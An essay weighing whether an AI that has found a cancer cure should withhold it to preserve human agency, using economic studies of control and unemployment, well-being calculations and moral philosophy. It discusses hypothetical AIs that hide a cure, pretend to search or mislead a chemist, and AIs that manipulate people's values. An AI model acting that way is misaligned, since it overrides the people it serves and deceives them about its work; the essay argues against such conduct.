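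Economists have measured how much people value making their own decisions by offering them more money to give up control. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Bartling, Fehr and Herz let participants keep a decision that affected their own and a partner's earnings, or hand it to the partner. They found the point at which each participant was willing to hand it over, then asked the participant to value two gambles with the same odds and payments as the two options, but with no decision attached. The large majority had kept control even though the gamble that matched keeping it was worth less to them, so they must have valued control for its own sake.

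In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants estimated the chance that they and a partner would each answer a quiz question correctly, then chose which of them to bet on. Given those estimates, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of the choices if they had cared only about money. They did so in 64.9 per cent, and on average gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of their expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

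In the experiment, as an earlier version of the paper reports (Owens, Grossman and Fackler 2012), 108 participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, could win $20 if the person they bet on was right. To keep control, the average participant accepted a chance of winning that was three to six percentage points lower, giving up $0.62 to $1.19 in expected winnings. But the most common amount given up was zero. By the stricter of two counts, 18 of the 69 people whose choices were consistent paid to keep control, six paid to avoid it, and 45 did neither.

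The main figure in the 2012 version is also lower: participants bet on themselves in 59.9 per cent of choices. That version reports 64.9 per cent only for a group of 22 who never wrote down their estimates. The researchers suspect that the others bet on themselves less often because they could see on the screen that it was the worse choice. The preference for control is probably real, since it appeared in two different designs, but its size depends on how the question is asked. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023) also found a preference for choosing for oneself in a large online sample, with wide differences between people.

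People may be satisfied with a very small part in the decision. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites research in which people refused to use algorithms that predicted far better than they could unless they could slightly influence the predicted result.

These premiums concern a person's control over her own outcome. If a doctor recommended a treatment with a 50 per cent chance of working, a patient with the average preference from the quiz would accept a chance of about 43 to 46 per cent to choose the treatment herself. An AI that discovers a new drug leaves that choice with her. The experiments don't measure how much she would give up for humans, rather than a machine, to discover the drug. Unless she is a cancer researcher, she wouldn't have taken part in the discovery either way. The participants also stood to lose about a dollar, and nobody knows whether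 they would have kept as much control if they had stood to lose years of life.

### What losing a job does to life satisfaction

The closest large body of evidence on losing a role comes from people who have lost their jobs. Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998), in *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?*, used surveys that questioned the same working-age men in Germany year after year. They compared each man's satisfaction with and without a job, which rules out the possibility that unemployed men were simply less happy to begin with. Unemployment greatly reduced satisfaction, and lost income explained only a small part of the fall. Winkelmann and Winkelmann, in *Unemployment*, attributed between 85 and 93 per cent of the harm to something other than money, so paying a man his full wage would restore at most 15 per cent of the satisfaction he lost.

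*Unemployment, (Re)employment and Wellbeing*, an evidence review by What Works Wellbeing, finds that unemployed people's satisfaction is about 0.5 points lower than that of people in work, on a scale from 0 to 10. A scientist who lost her work to an AI but kept her salary would probably lose somewhat less satisfaction, and less still if she also kept her laboratory and colleagues.

Losing a role may hurt less when everyone loses it together. IZA World of Labor's *Unemployment and happiness* reports that unemployment is worse for people where the norm of working is strong, for example because few others are out of work. Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1995), in *Happiness and unemployment*, found that being outside the labour force did much less harm than being unemployed. Retired people, for example, aren't expected to have a job. If nobody expected humans to do research any more, former researchers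 might feel more like retired people than unemployed ones.

Job losses also harm people who keep their jobs. *New measures of the costs of unemployment* (Helliwell and Huang, 2011) used two large American surveys and found that when local unemployment rises by one percentage point, the well-being of people still in work falls about as much as if their household income had dropped by 4 per cent. Across the whole population, it estimated this indirect effect at fifteen times the loss from lower incomes. Counting only displaced scientists could therefore leave out most of the harm. But people in work may be reacting to the fear of losing their own income, which a safe AI that only took over research would not necessarily cause.

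These studies compare people without jobs to people with jobs in the same society, so they don't measure what people would lose if humanity no longer took part in discovery. Everyone would lose that at the same time, leaving researchers nobody to compare them with. A bus driver who never worked in science might still mind living in a world where people no longer find things out for themselves, but a study of unemployment couldn't detect that.

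### Should an AI put agency first?

Some researchers think that protecting agency should not depend on working out how much it is worth. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that it isn't enough for an AI to do what people intend, because a powerful AI can change what they intend. Simplifying people's goals may be easier for it than satisfying them. People might also not notice that they have lost control, because they can go on feeling in control. Mitelut and colleagues therefore want an AI to evaluate its effects on agency separately from how well it does its task.

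They illustrate the danger with a simulation of a person who chooses 10,000 times among four options that pay equally well in the long run. When only random influences change how much she values each option, she goes on choosing all four. An AI then recommends whichever option looks best and raises its value to her by one two-hundredth of the size of the random influences. She ends up choosing almost nothing else. When the simulation limits how far the AI can shift her values, she keeps more of her options. The simulation assumes that recommendations change what she values, so it shows how people could lose options but not how likely this is. An AI that finds a drug for pancreatic cancer doesn't change anyone's tastes in this way.

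Mitelut and colleagues define agency as a person's ability, in the future, to choose among several goals that serve her well-being and to achieve the ones she chooses. They give each goal a value f, which depends on how useful it is and how well she can achieve it. Her agency at time t is the sum of these values:

F(t) = f(goal 1) + f(goal 2) + … + f(goal k)

Before acting, the AI works out what each affected person's goals would be worth afterwards. If a goal would become less valuable or harder to achieve, the AI multiplies its value by a penalty factor, ζ. It then chooses the action with the highest total of expected human approval and the value of everyone's goals after penalties. Mitelut and colleagues say this allows for the possibility that no economic gain could outweigh a loss of agency.

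As written, the formula does not achieve this. The penalty multiplies what is left of a goal's value, so if a goal disappears completely, the result is zero however severe the penalty is. Applying the penalty to the size of the loss instead could fix this.

Even with that change, the proposal doesn't support withholding a cure. A patient who dies of cancer loses all her goals, so the formula also penalises an AI for staying silent. Suppose everyone has ten goals of equal value. If the AI stays silent for a year and 5 million patients die as a result, they lose 50 million goals. If it publishes the cure, 9 million researchers each lose one goal, that of finding it. If every lost goal carries the same penalty, the AI should publish.

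Mitelut and colleagues also use a cancer cure as an example, and they want the AI to find it without reducing the agency of patients or society. As a practical shortcut, they suggest checking an AI's actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes the right to life. Under their proposal, the objection to forcing patients to take the cure would be much clearer than any objection to finding it.

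They consider the objection that protecting agency would hamper progress and limit the problems AI could solve, and reply that they "agree but do not have a solution". They repeat that superhuman AI will probably remove human agency if nobody protects it, and add that people already bear a similar burden when they consider how their actions affect one another. They accept a slowdown without estimating how long it would last or how many people it would harm. Their argument is mostly about the danger of losing control to AI, so it is much stronger for a safety delay than for restraint by an AI known to be safe. Their question about who has the right to decide that people should give up most of their agency still applies to a safe AI.

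A reader of a forum summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* objected that agency is one of the many human values an AI should learn. One of the paper's authors replied that agency needs priority because people's values are flexible and an AI could gradually wear them down. That is a good reason to stop an AI from manipulating people, but it doesn't explain why a scientist's role should take priority over the life of a patient, who has no agency if she dies.

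### Both sides in one unit

If agency is one value among many, its loss can be compared with the harm from delay. The WELLBY, one point of life satisfaction on a 0–10 scale for one person for one year, allows a rough comparison. In the earlier cancer example, a one-year delay led to 5 million deaths and the loss of 75 million life-years, at 15 for each death. If these patients would have rated their lives at 7 out of 10, and being dead counts as 0, each life-year equals 7 WELLBYs and the delay loses 525 million WELLBYs (75 million × 7).

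UNESCO counted the equivalent of about 8.9 million full-time researchers in all fields in 2018, so 9 million is a reasonable estimate, though probably a little low by now. If an AI took over their work and each lost one point of life satisfaction, twice the gap that What Works Wellbeing reports for unemployment, a year of restraint would prevent a loss of 9 million WELLBYs. The patients' loss is 58 times as large. Even if every researcher would have fallen from complete satisfaction to none, restraint would prevent a loss of only 90 million WELLBYs. Both estimates include all researchers, most of whom do not work on cancer.

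The number of people who lose something matters far more. If the harm to everyone else were fifteen times the researchers' loss, the total would rise to 144 million WELLBYs, a little over a quarter of the patients' loss. If all 8.2 billion people alive lost something, a loss of about 0.06 points each would equal the patients' loss. That is roughly one point less life satisfaction per person for 23 days of the year.

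The table shows how the balance changes under other assumptions. The last two columns give the loss per person at which restraint would break even, first if only the 9 million researchers bear the loss and then if everyone does.

| Assumptions | Cost of a one-year delay, in WELLBYs | Break-even loss per researcher | Break-even loss per person alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million deaths, 15 life-years each, 7 WELLBYs a year | 525 million | 58 points | 0.06 points |
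| 5 million deaths, 10 life-years each, 5 WELLBYs a year | 250 million | 28 points | 0.03 points |
| 5 million deaths, 20 life-years each, 8 WELLBYs a year | 800 million | 89 points | 0.10 points |
| A cure that prevents only 500,000 deaths a year | 53 million | 6 points | 0.006 points |
| Cures for many diseases that prevent 16.5 million deaths a year | 1.7 billion | 193 points | 0.21 points |

The scale has only ten points, so the researchers' loss could outweigh the patients' only if the cure prevented relatively few deaths. Even then, every researcher in every field would have to lose about six points. Discounting at 3 per cent a year doesn't change this, since it only reduces the 525 million to about 420 million.

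The last row of the table, in which AI cures many diseases, fits Togelius's worry better than the cancer example. Few people outside cancer research would feel a loss if AI cured one disease. They might if AI made all the discoveries, but restraint would then have to cover all of medicine, and the delay would lead to many more deaths. The row's 16.5 million deaths are half of the roughly 33 million a year that, by the earlier rough estimate, happen because nobody can yet treat the disease well enough. A loss of about 0.2 points for everyone alive would balance those deaths. That is two-fifths of the gap between unemployed people and people with jobs.

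No one knows whether everyone would lose even 0.06 points. Life satisfaction typically varies between people by about two points, so surveys of roughly 15,000 people before and after would probably detect a change that small. But they couldn't show whether AI science or something else, such as a recession, had caused it. Many people are proud of what humanity has discovered, and some of them would surely miss that pride, but others take medicines every day without knowing who discovered them.

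The 0.06 points also has to be a net loss, after subtracting what people gain from the cure. Someone with a high inherited risk of cancer, like Emma Pierson, would be less afraid, and relatives would have their parents and partners for longer. If each death made three relatives one point less satisfied for a year, they would lose 15 million WELLBYs from a one-year delay, more than the researchers would lose without the delay. A cure would only postpone much of this grief, because most of the patients would still die before their children, but the extra years together also matter to the family.

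The WELLBY measures satisfaction, so it leaves out goods such as achievement and humanity's direction of its own progress. Hurka and Bradford think achievement is good in itself, whatever it feels like. To justify the delay in the cancer example, these goods would have to be worth about as much as 75 million years of life. That is a lot to claim for the discovery of one cure, especially since the patients would also have spent those years working, achieving things and making their own choices. Such a high value is easier to believe for the whole of human science, but holding all of it back would do more harm too. Weighing the sum of small losses to billions of people against deaths is also morally controversial, whichever is larger.

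In these sums, a year of restraint protects people's roles for only that year. This is right for a scientist's work, which the AI would take over as soon as the restraint ended. But a year in which a country settled how to govern AI could benefit people long afterwards. If the benefit lasted thirty years, about 0.002 points per person per year would be enough to offset the welfare loss from the cancer delay. This would favour restraint only if the country could not hold the same debate while the AI worked on the cure.

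## Can preserving human agency justify withholding a cure?

The break-even calculation counted only how satisfied people feel. Some supporters of restraint think that solving our own problems matters whether or not it makes anyone more satisfied. Their case has three premises:

1. Solving our own problems is valuable in itself.
2. An AI that solves them for us removes that value.
3. The value outweighs the deaths that restraint would cause.

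If all three are true, an AI should hold back even when it already has the cure. Togelius's answer at NeurIPS comes close to this argument, but he was objecting to machines that would end human science, not one that had found a single cure.

### Is it valuable to solve our own problems?

Most people accept the first premise in ordinary life. A parent lets a child struggle with a jigsaw puzzle instead of finishing it for her, and a novelist would not want a friend to write his last chapter, even if the friend wrote it well. In both cases the purpose is to do the work oneself, and nobody suffers from the delay.

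People care much more that a disease ends than that they are the ones to end it. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. Eradicating it took vaccinators in dozens of countries and was one of the greatest things people have ever done together. The last natural case was in 1977. If a better vaccine had ended the disease in 1957, the achievement would have been smaller and fewer people could have taken part, but hardly anyone would regret that.

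People feel the same about cures they owe to luck. Quinine, the first effective treatment for malaria, occurs naturally in the bark of a South American tree, and nobody wishes the tree had never existed so that chemists could have invented the drug. Solving a problem ourselves therefore seems valuable mainly when somebody has to solve it, so the value of doing the work is a poor reason to keep it necessary.

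Not having caused a disease doesn't by itself justify withholding the means to stop it. A supporter of restraint can correctly say that an AI that holds back doesn't create cancer and only leaves people with a task they already had, but the same would be true of a doctor who withheld the smallpox vaccine.

*The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* has a version of the premise that is easier to accept, in which discovery gets its worth from human judgement about which problems matter and what counts as a breakthrough. But people decided long ago that cancer matters, and they would keep that judgement if an AI did the research. This version supports letting people set the goals of science, but it gives them no reason to refuse a cure they have asked for.

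### Would a cure from an AI take the value away?

Very few people have ever helped to find a cure. A baker in Lima who takes penicillin for an infected tooth had no part in Alexander Fleming's discovery of it in London in 1928, or in the work of the chemists who turned it into a drug. If an AI had discovered penicillin, she would have taken the same pill and still had no part in finding it. The second premise is plausible for the nine million or so people who do research, and for students who hope to join them, but almost everyone else already relies on other people to find cures.

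Supporters of restraint can reply that humanity solves its problems as a group. People say "we" landed on the Moon, though only twelve men have walked on it, and a baker can be proud of penicillin in the same way. But an AI's cure might also belong to the group, since people built the AI, trained it on papers that people had written and set it to work on cancer. Astronomers get the credit for what they discover with a telescope. The comparison gets weaker the more the AI does by itself. An AI that chose the problem, planned the experiments and understood the results would be more like a former pupil, whose discoveries her teacher can't claim.

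The reply also has an older and more serious political version. Henry Campbell-Bannerman, shortly before he became British prime minister in 1905, said that good government could never be a substitute for government by the people themselves. Opponents of colonial rule likewise argued for decades that fair courts and new railways did not make up for having foreigners in charge. If an AI solves all of humanity's problems, people may be in the same position as the subjects of a well-run colony.

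But opponents of colonial rule did not generally think that self-government required them to refuse foreign medicine. During a plague epidemic in Pune in 1897, British officials sent soldiers to search houses and took people away by force. Indians were so angry at this compulsion that a group of nationalists assassinated the official in charge. Gandhi did oppose smallpox vaccination, but he thought it was dirty, dangerous and contrary to religion, and those objections would have applied equally to an Indian invention. After independence, India's government ran its own campaign against smallpox, using large amounts of vaccine donated by the Soviet Union, and the country had its last case in 1975. A country can accept a foreign drug and still govern itself if it decides how the drug is used.

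By that standard, an AI that hid a cure to protect human self-government would be acting like a colonial governor, because it would have decided what was good for people, and how many of them should die for it, without asking them. A public vote to refuse the AI's help would at least be self-government, though it would matter a great deal whether the people at risk had agreed.

The old claim applies better to a world in which AI does nearly everything. People there might still vote, but they could no longer understand the choices and would follow the AI's advice on most of them. That would be a real loss of self-government, but a cure for pancreatic cancer doesn't cause it.

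### Many small losses and one death

The third premise weighs the value of solving our own problems against deaths. Many philosophers think some losses are too small to weigh against a death, no matter how many people bear them. T. M. Scanlon gives a related example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which Bertram reproduces in *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006). Jones is in a television station's transmitter room when equipment falls on his arm, crushing his hand and giving him agonising electric shocks. Nobody can free him without turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and millions of people are watching a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, however many people are watching.

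His reason comes from contractualism, his theory of right and wrong. It holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it, and that each person may object to a principle only on behalf of herself or another single person. Jones's hour of agony gives him a stronger complaint than a viewer who would miss fifteen minutes of football, so the viewer has to give way. Adding more viewers doesn't change this, because none of them has a stronger complaint than the first and no single person suffers the disappointment of millions.

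In the break-even calculation, a loss of 0.06 points of life satisfaction for everyone alive would equal the deaths from a one-year delay to a cancer cure. On Scanlon's theory, losses to different people cannot be added together like this. The theory compares what each person loses, and no one loses more than 0.06 points, while each patient loses about fifteen years of life.

Supporters of restraint also couldn't appeal directly to the greatness of human science. *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* (Munoz-Dardé 2019) explains that Scanlon doesn't let people reject a principle by appealing directly to impersonal values such as natural beauty or cultural goods. Humanity's record of discovery would count only because of what losing it would mean to particular people.

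Those people's complaints need not be about their well-being, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rule that distributes burdens by race. Someone can object to it even if a lottery would have given her the same burden, because the rule fails to respect her. A scientist might object that an AI that does all the research treats her efforts as worthless. This is probably the best way to make the case for agency in Scanlon's terms. But a patient can reply that she will die if the AI keeps quiet about her cure, and that its silence also treats her illness as an opportunity for other people.

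Bertram doubted that Scanlon's judgement about Jones would match most people's moral convictions. One of Bertram's readers accepted the judgement, but on the grounds that rescuing Jones saves him from harm while the viewers only lose a benefit. If that explains it, the example is weaker evidence against adding up small losses. The example would also apply less well to scientists, who would be losing something they already have, than to most of the public, who would be more like the viewers.

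John Taurek doubted that numbers should count at all. In his best-known example, David needs all of a scarce drug to survive, while five other people need only a fifth of it each (summarised in Lawlor, 2006, *Taurek, numbers and probabilities*). Taurek would toss a coin to decide whom to save. According to Sanders, he would do so even if the choice were between one person and ten billion. In *Should the numbers count?*, Taurek (1977) argued that suffering doesn't add up across people, so many people's minor headaches don't amount to anyone's migraine.

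If Taurek is right, 5 million dying patients count for no more than one, but the small losses of 8 billion other people don't add up either. The AI would have to choose between one person who will die and another who will miss having a part in the cure. Taurek had an argument that might favour the second person. Suppose you can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. If the second stranger could choose, he would be allowed to save his own arm. Taurek thought that whatever is permissible for him is permissible for you, so you aren't obliged to save the life. By the same reasoning, if a scientist is allowed to put her career before a stranger's life, an AI is allowed to do it for her.

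Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that people may give priority to themselves, but this doesn't allow anyone else to give them the same priority. Someone who would lose nothing by helping either of two strangers ought to help the one whose life is at stake. His reply fits an AI well, since it would give up no career by publishing a cure. Parfit also thought that fifty people's headaches could together be as bad as one migraine. He suggested that if we still want to help the one person who faces something terrible, it may be because that person would otherwise be the worst off. That reason also favours the patients, because a woman who dies of cancer at 50 is much worse off than a scientist who has to change careers at 50.

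### Which losses can outweigh a life?

Alex Voorhoeve, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, takes what Mann (2026) calls a middle ground between adding up all losses and adding up none. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) starts from two common judgements. Many people would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than one from death. Many would also save one person from death rather than any number of people from a very minor harm.

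Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, turns these judgements into two questions about one young adult who will die without treatment. Is there any number of people you should save from paraplegia instead? Is there any number you should save from a day's mild headache instead? The table shows how 532 people, mostly philosophy students and readers of a philosophy mailing list, answered in an online survey.

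| Could enough cases of paraplegia outweigh the life? | Could enough headaches? | Share of answers | A view that agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 63.9% | Voorhoeve's |
| No | No | 31.2% | Always help the worst off as much as possible |
| Yes | Yes | 4.1% | Add up everyone's welfare |
| No | Yes | 0.8% | None that Voorhoeve discusses |

Prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, also belongs in the third row. It gives the dying person extra weight, but enough headaches would still outweigh him. Voorhoeve warns that the sample probably doesn't represent even philosophers, because people who already cared about the question were more likely to answer.

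On Voorhoeve's test, a loss can be weighed against a death only if the person facing it would be allowed to avoid it instead of saving a stranger's life. A man may spend his own money to avoid becoming paraplegic rather than to cure a stranger's fatal illness, but he may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache. Voorhoeve would add up the losses that pass the test, giving greater ones more weight, and ignore the rest.

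Critics argue that the test leads to inconsistent choices. Losing a finger might be too small a loss to weigh against a death, but large enough to weigh against paraplegia. Voorhoeve's view could then favour saving a billion people's fingers over saving a thousand people from paraplegia. If saving one dying man were a third option, the view would favour the thousand people instead, although the man would still die. Voorhoeve replies that ordinary promises work similarly, since a promise you end up not keeping can still rule out some of your other options. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, thinks Voorhoeve's view leads to circular choices and that he hasn't solved the problem. Patrick Tomlin has raised further doubts about the view's consistency, and Mann defends it against him in *The relevance view*. An AI deciding whether to publish a cure has only two options,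 so the problem of circular choices doesn't arise.

Voorhoeve's test removes most of the case for restraint. A member of the public might be sorry that a machine found the cure, but she could hardly justify letting a stranger die to spare herself that feeling. Her loss therefore doesn't count, even when billions of others share it. Without those losses, nothing in the break-even calculation could balance the deaths from delaying a major cure.

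A researcher's loss of her work to AI could count as a reason to withhold a cure. Many people would say that she may refuse to give up a lifelong vocation to save one stranger, much as she may refuse to give up an arm. But a year of restraint protects only one more year of her work, and letting someone die for that is much harder to defend. Even if that year did count, there are about 9 million researchers in all fields, and delaying the cancer cure by a year leads to 5 million deaths. To justify the delay, an extra year of work for fewer than two researchers would have to outweigh each death.

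### Losing any part in shaping the future

Supporters of restraint can reply that the loss they fear is large. A reader who commented on an online defence of Togelius suggested asking people whether they would accept a life without disease in which they mattered to nothing and lived as pampered captives. The reader expected opinions on that question to be much more divided, which seems right. Most people would say that nobody has to accept comfortable confinement for life to save a stranger. If having no part in shaping the future is like that, it passes Voorhoeve's test, and everyone alive would suffer it. Togelius adds that the loss would be permanent, so everyone born later would suffer it too.

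This is the most convincing form of the third premise, but a single cure wouldn't cause such a loss. If an AI cured pancreatic cancer, people would still run their governments, raise their children and research everything else. Only an AI that did nearly everything would cause a loss great enough to outweigh millions of deaths. The argument is persuasive only if its second premise is about a single cure and its third is about the end of all human endeavour.

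Supporters might answer that human endeavour would end gradually, one cure at a time, and that no single cure would seem to go too far. But if it took a thousand cures to end human science, each would be responsible for roughly a thousandth of the loss, while if any one were withheld, patients who needed it would die. The last few might matter more than the first, which is a reason to be careful near the end but a weak reason to begin by withholding a cure for cancer.

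Preventing a permanent loss of human agency requires permanent restraint, because restraint that ends after thirty years only postpones the loss by thirty years. The costs of restraint would then be permanent too. About 130 million people are born each year. If keeping AI out of medicine caused 16.5 million additional deaths a year, as in the earlier example of cures for many diseases, about one person in eight would eventually die earlier because of it. At 15 life-years lost per death, the average loss would be just under two years of life per person. This loss could also grow over time, since a lasting slowdown would delay each later cure by more than the last.

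Many people would probably give up two years of their own lives to keep a world that people still run, and that trade is not absurd. But two years is an average, and few people would lose that amount. Seven in eight would lose nothing, while the rest would lose fifteen years on average, and those who died as children would lose more than sixty. If AI could also reverse ageing, as Bostrom supposes, everyone would lose far more. The trade is also necessary only if people can't keep helping to shape the future while AI does medical research.

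### Is withholding a cure a harm or a failure to help?

Many people think harming someone is worse than failing to help them, even when the result is the same. If an AI is only failing to help when it withholds a cure, its restraint might be easier to justify.

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people ought to prevent something very bad whenever they can do so without giving up anything of comparable importance. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Scanlon accepts a weaker principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the Rescue Principle, that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad when this takes only a slight or moderate sacrifice. An AI would sacrifice almost nothing by publishing a cure. Under Singer's principle, it could withhold the cure only if what the scientists would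 lose is comparable in importance to the patients' deaths.

Singer's critics often object that his principle demands too much, because people who rescued every child they could would have no money or time left for their own lives. The objection is reasonable for people, but it hardly applies to an AI that could save millions of them by answering a question.

In 1975 another philosopher, James Rachels, compared two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. One drowns the child in the bath. The other goes in to do the same, finds the child has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels saw no moral difference between them. His example shows letting someone die can be as bad as killing, at least when saving them is easy and the motive is bad. It doesn't show that killing and letting die are always equally bad, and hardly anyone thinks a person who gives nothing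 to famine relief is as bad as a poisoner.

In an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, argued that a pause for safety would probably do grave harm to billions of people by delaying medical progress. He wrote that if he had cancer and someone stopped the cure from being developed in time, that person would have harmed him, even if they preferred to call it a forgone benefit. The same question of whether delay harms people or only forgoes a benefit arises when the purpose is to preserve human agency.

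A critic replied that people sue a factory whose pollution gives them cancer, because it has harmed them, but nobody sues a scientist who retires a year before she would have discovered the cure, or an agency that refuses her a grant. Barnett answered with the example of a surgeon who can't operate because someone is holding a gun to his head. Barnett thought that a government that forcibly stops AI companies from speeding up medicine harms patients, just as the gunman clearly does. The critic agreed about the gunman but noted that a surgeon who walks out mid-operation also harms the patient, without using force.

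The critic later conceded that anyone who dies suffers a harm, but maintained that the disease is responsible for it. The critic preferred to say that regulation has a cost in lives, because saying that it "causes harm" places an unfair burden on its supporters. People expect a stronger justification for a harmful policy than for one that fails to prevent harm.

Lawsuits are a less reliable test than the critic supposed. South African campaigners successfully sued their government for restricting nevirapine, but that drug already existed, and the critic's examples are all about cures that nobody has found yet. Barnett is right that the choice of word makes no difference to a count of deaths. It matters when someone asks how strong a justification restraint needs, and the answer depends on what the AI or its owners do.

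An AI that hides a cure it has found is close to the man who watches his cousin drown. It could easily save the patients, but it keeps quiet because their illness is useful to somebody else. Scanlon thinks it is wrong for a doctor to withhold a drug from one patient in order to use that patient's organs to save five others, because prospective patients could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it. But he thinks a doctor who is short of the drug may give it to five patients who need it and let one die. An AI too busy with malaria to work on cancer would be like the doctor who is short of the drug. An AI that hides a cure so that scientists still have a disease to work on is more like the doctor who wants the organs, because its plan works only if patients stay ill. The comparison isn't exact, since the scientists need the disease to continue but don't need anyone to die. If a chemist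 asks about the compound and the AI misleads her, it also obstructs someone trying to help.

An AI that doesn't look for a cure is more like the scientist who retires early. Even Barnett separates blocking medical progress from merely declining to contribute to it. But a scientist who keeps working gives up years of her own life, while an AI needs only computing power to keep searching, so the AI has much less of an excuse. It also matters what people have asked the AI to do. If a hospital sets an AI to search for cures and the AI only pretends to search, it is like the surgeon who walks out of the operation.

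If nobody ever builds the AI, nobody is withholding a cure. Patients could complain, as they can now, that society spent too little on medical research, but no one promised them this AI, and no one could say which of them it would have saved. Most people would call this a failure to help, perhaps a forgivable one, though under Singer's principle it could still be very serious.

Forbidding other people to use the AI is much closer to doing harm. The philosopher Jeff McMahan imagines someone jumping from a burning building towards a net a firefighter has placed. If the firefighter moves his own net to catch two other people, he lets the jumper die, but if an enemy of the jumper takes the net away, the enemy kills him. A government that bans hospitals from using a company's AI would remove help that it did not provide. Unlike a ban on an unapproved drug, this ban would not protect the patients.

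If the delay is equally long, the same number of patients die whether people withhold a cure or never build the AI that would find it, so someone who cares only about welfare would judge the two choices equally bad. For anyone who thinks harming is worse than failing to help, restraint is easiest to defend when people decide not to build the AI in the first place.

### Is the cancer case a pretext?

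Some defenders of Togelius object to the cancer example itself. *In defence of the human agency* (2025), a LessWrong post about the NeurIPS panel, compares it to "think of the children", a phrase people use to shut down arguments about measures that would otherwise be hard to defend. The writer thinks Togelius's critics are using an extreme medical case, which nobody wants to oppose, to win acceptance for ending any need for human intellectual effort. The writer argues that technology built out of compassion for the extreme case inevitably spreads to everything else, and fears that humans will end up as a superintelligence's healthy, immortal pets.

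One reader said that saving people from cancer is not a fake goal, because most people have watched someone die of it and fear getting it themselves. The same reader noted that people who say "think of the children" usually want to restrict what others do, but here Togelius's side wants the restrictions. Another reader would understand someone accepting a higher risk of cancer for a more meaningful life, but didn't want anyone else to make that choice for him. He also asked why people shouldn't give up cars and hot water too, if curing one disease leads to the end of all meaning.

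The post makes a fair point about how people use the example. Clune's group is trying to build an AI scientist for research in general, and Javorsky complains that AI companies use cancer to promote a superintelligence that medicine may not need. People can agree that patients should get a cure without agreeing that machines should do all of science. Some readers who rejected the comparison with "think of the children" still worried about what automation would do to everyone else's work.

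But if the cancer case is a pretext, the sensible response is to accept the cure and argue about the rest. The writer thinks this is impossible because the exception will always spread. Some exceptions do spread, as in the American opioid epidemic, which began with drugs that doctors prescribed for pain. But others stay limited for a long time. Doctors have given patients morphine for about two centuries, and most governments still forbid its sale for pleasure.

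An AI that could cure cancer could probably do most other research as well, so confining it to medicine would take laws and people willing to enforce them. Anyone who doubts that such laws would last has a reason to demand them before the AI is built, or to oppose building it. Once the AI has found a cure, that doubt gives it little reason to withhold the cure. Publishing a drug's structure might make AI more popular, but it would not transfer anyone else's work to a machine.

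## What changes when those who pay are not those who keep the roles?

A scientist who gave up five years of her own life to go on working would wrong nobody. Keeping progress at human pace makes other people give up years of their lives, and most of them have never worked in research.

### Who pays and who keeps the work

High-income countries have 400 health researchers per million people and low-income countries have 7, according to WHO's *Health researchers (in full-time equivalent) per million inhabitants, by income group* (2025). Singapore has 1,243 and Zimbabwe has 0.2. The averages cover only 83 countries and include some old data, but no plausible correction would close a gap of more than fifty to one.

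Researchers in other fields are almost as concentrated. In 2013, 72 per cent of the world's researchers worked in the European Union, China, Russia, the United States or Japan, according to CONAHEC's *Report Shows Global Disparities in Where Researchers Work*. Europe and Northern America accounted for 49.1 per cent of research spending in 2023, and Eastern and South-Eastern Asia for another 39.9 per cent, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). Because China's share is large, it is only roughly right to say that rich countries keep the roles.

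Who bears the loss depends on which advance is delayed. Delaying a cancer cure would cause at least as many deaths per person in rich countries as in poor ones. *Global cancer statistics 2024* (Sung, Filho and colleagues, 2026) puts a man's risk of dying of cancer before 75 at about 12 per cent in more developed countries and 8 per cent in less developed ones. For women, the risk is 7 to 8 per cent almost everywhere.

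People with cancer are much less likely to survive in poor countries. About 87 per cent of women with breast cancer in high-income countries are alive five years after diagnosis, against about 42 per cent in low-income countries, according to *WHO calls for urgent action*, from the Pan American Health Organization. Much of that gap comes from late diagnosis and missing treatment, which an AI would not cause by keeping quiet about a new drug. Sung and colleagues report that prevention, early detection and existing treatment could avoid 48 per cent of cancer deaths worldwide and more than 60 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa.

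In rich countries, the people harmed by slower medical research are mainly old or ill, and many live in the same cities as the researchers. A cancer biologist in Boston and the patient who dies waiting for her results may use the same hospital. Hardly any of the researchers live among the poor, whose losses come more from slower growth, later improvements in farming and a longer wait for drugs they can afford.

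### Why the old, the sick and the poor should want an earlier date

Bostrom gives two reasons why people's interests in the timing of superintelligence differ. Someone who is likely to die soon may not survive a delay, and someone whose life is going badly has less to lose by taking a risk for a better one. The old, the sick and the poor should therefore prefer an earlier launch than healthy and comfortable people do.

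If the AI is safe, there is no gamble, and by Bostrom's measure everyone loses by waiting, though some lose far more than others. By his figures, a healthy 22-year-old has about a 0.3 per cent risk of dying during a five-year delay. In a rich country, roughly 30 per cent of 80-year-olds die within five years, so an 80-year-old is about a hundred times as likely to die before the cure arrives. The 22-year-old may also hope for a career in research, so she has something to gain from the delay.

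Life expectancy at birth is over 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. Bostrom uses this gap to answer the suggestion that the poor might favor waiting because their populations are young. The gap is considerably smaller when measured by the years that people alive now have left, because poor countries have so many young people, but people in the richest countries still have more years left on average.

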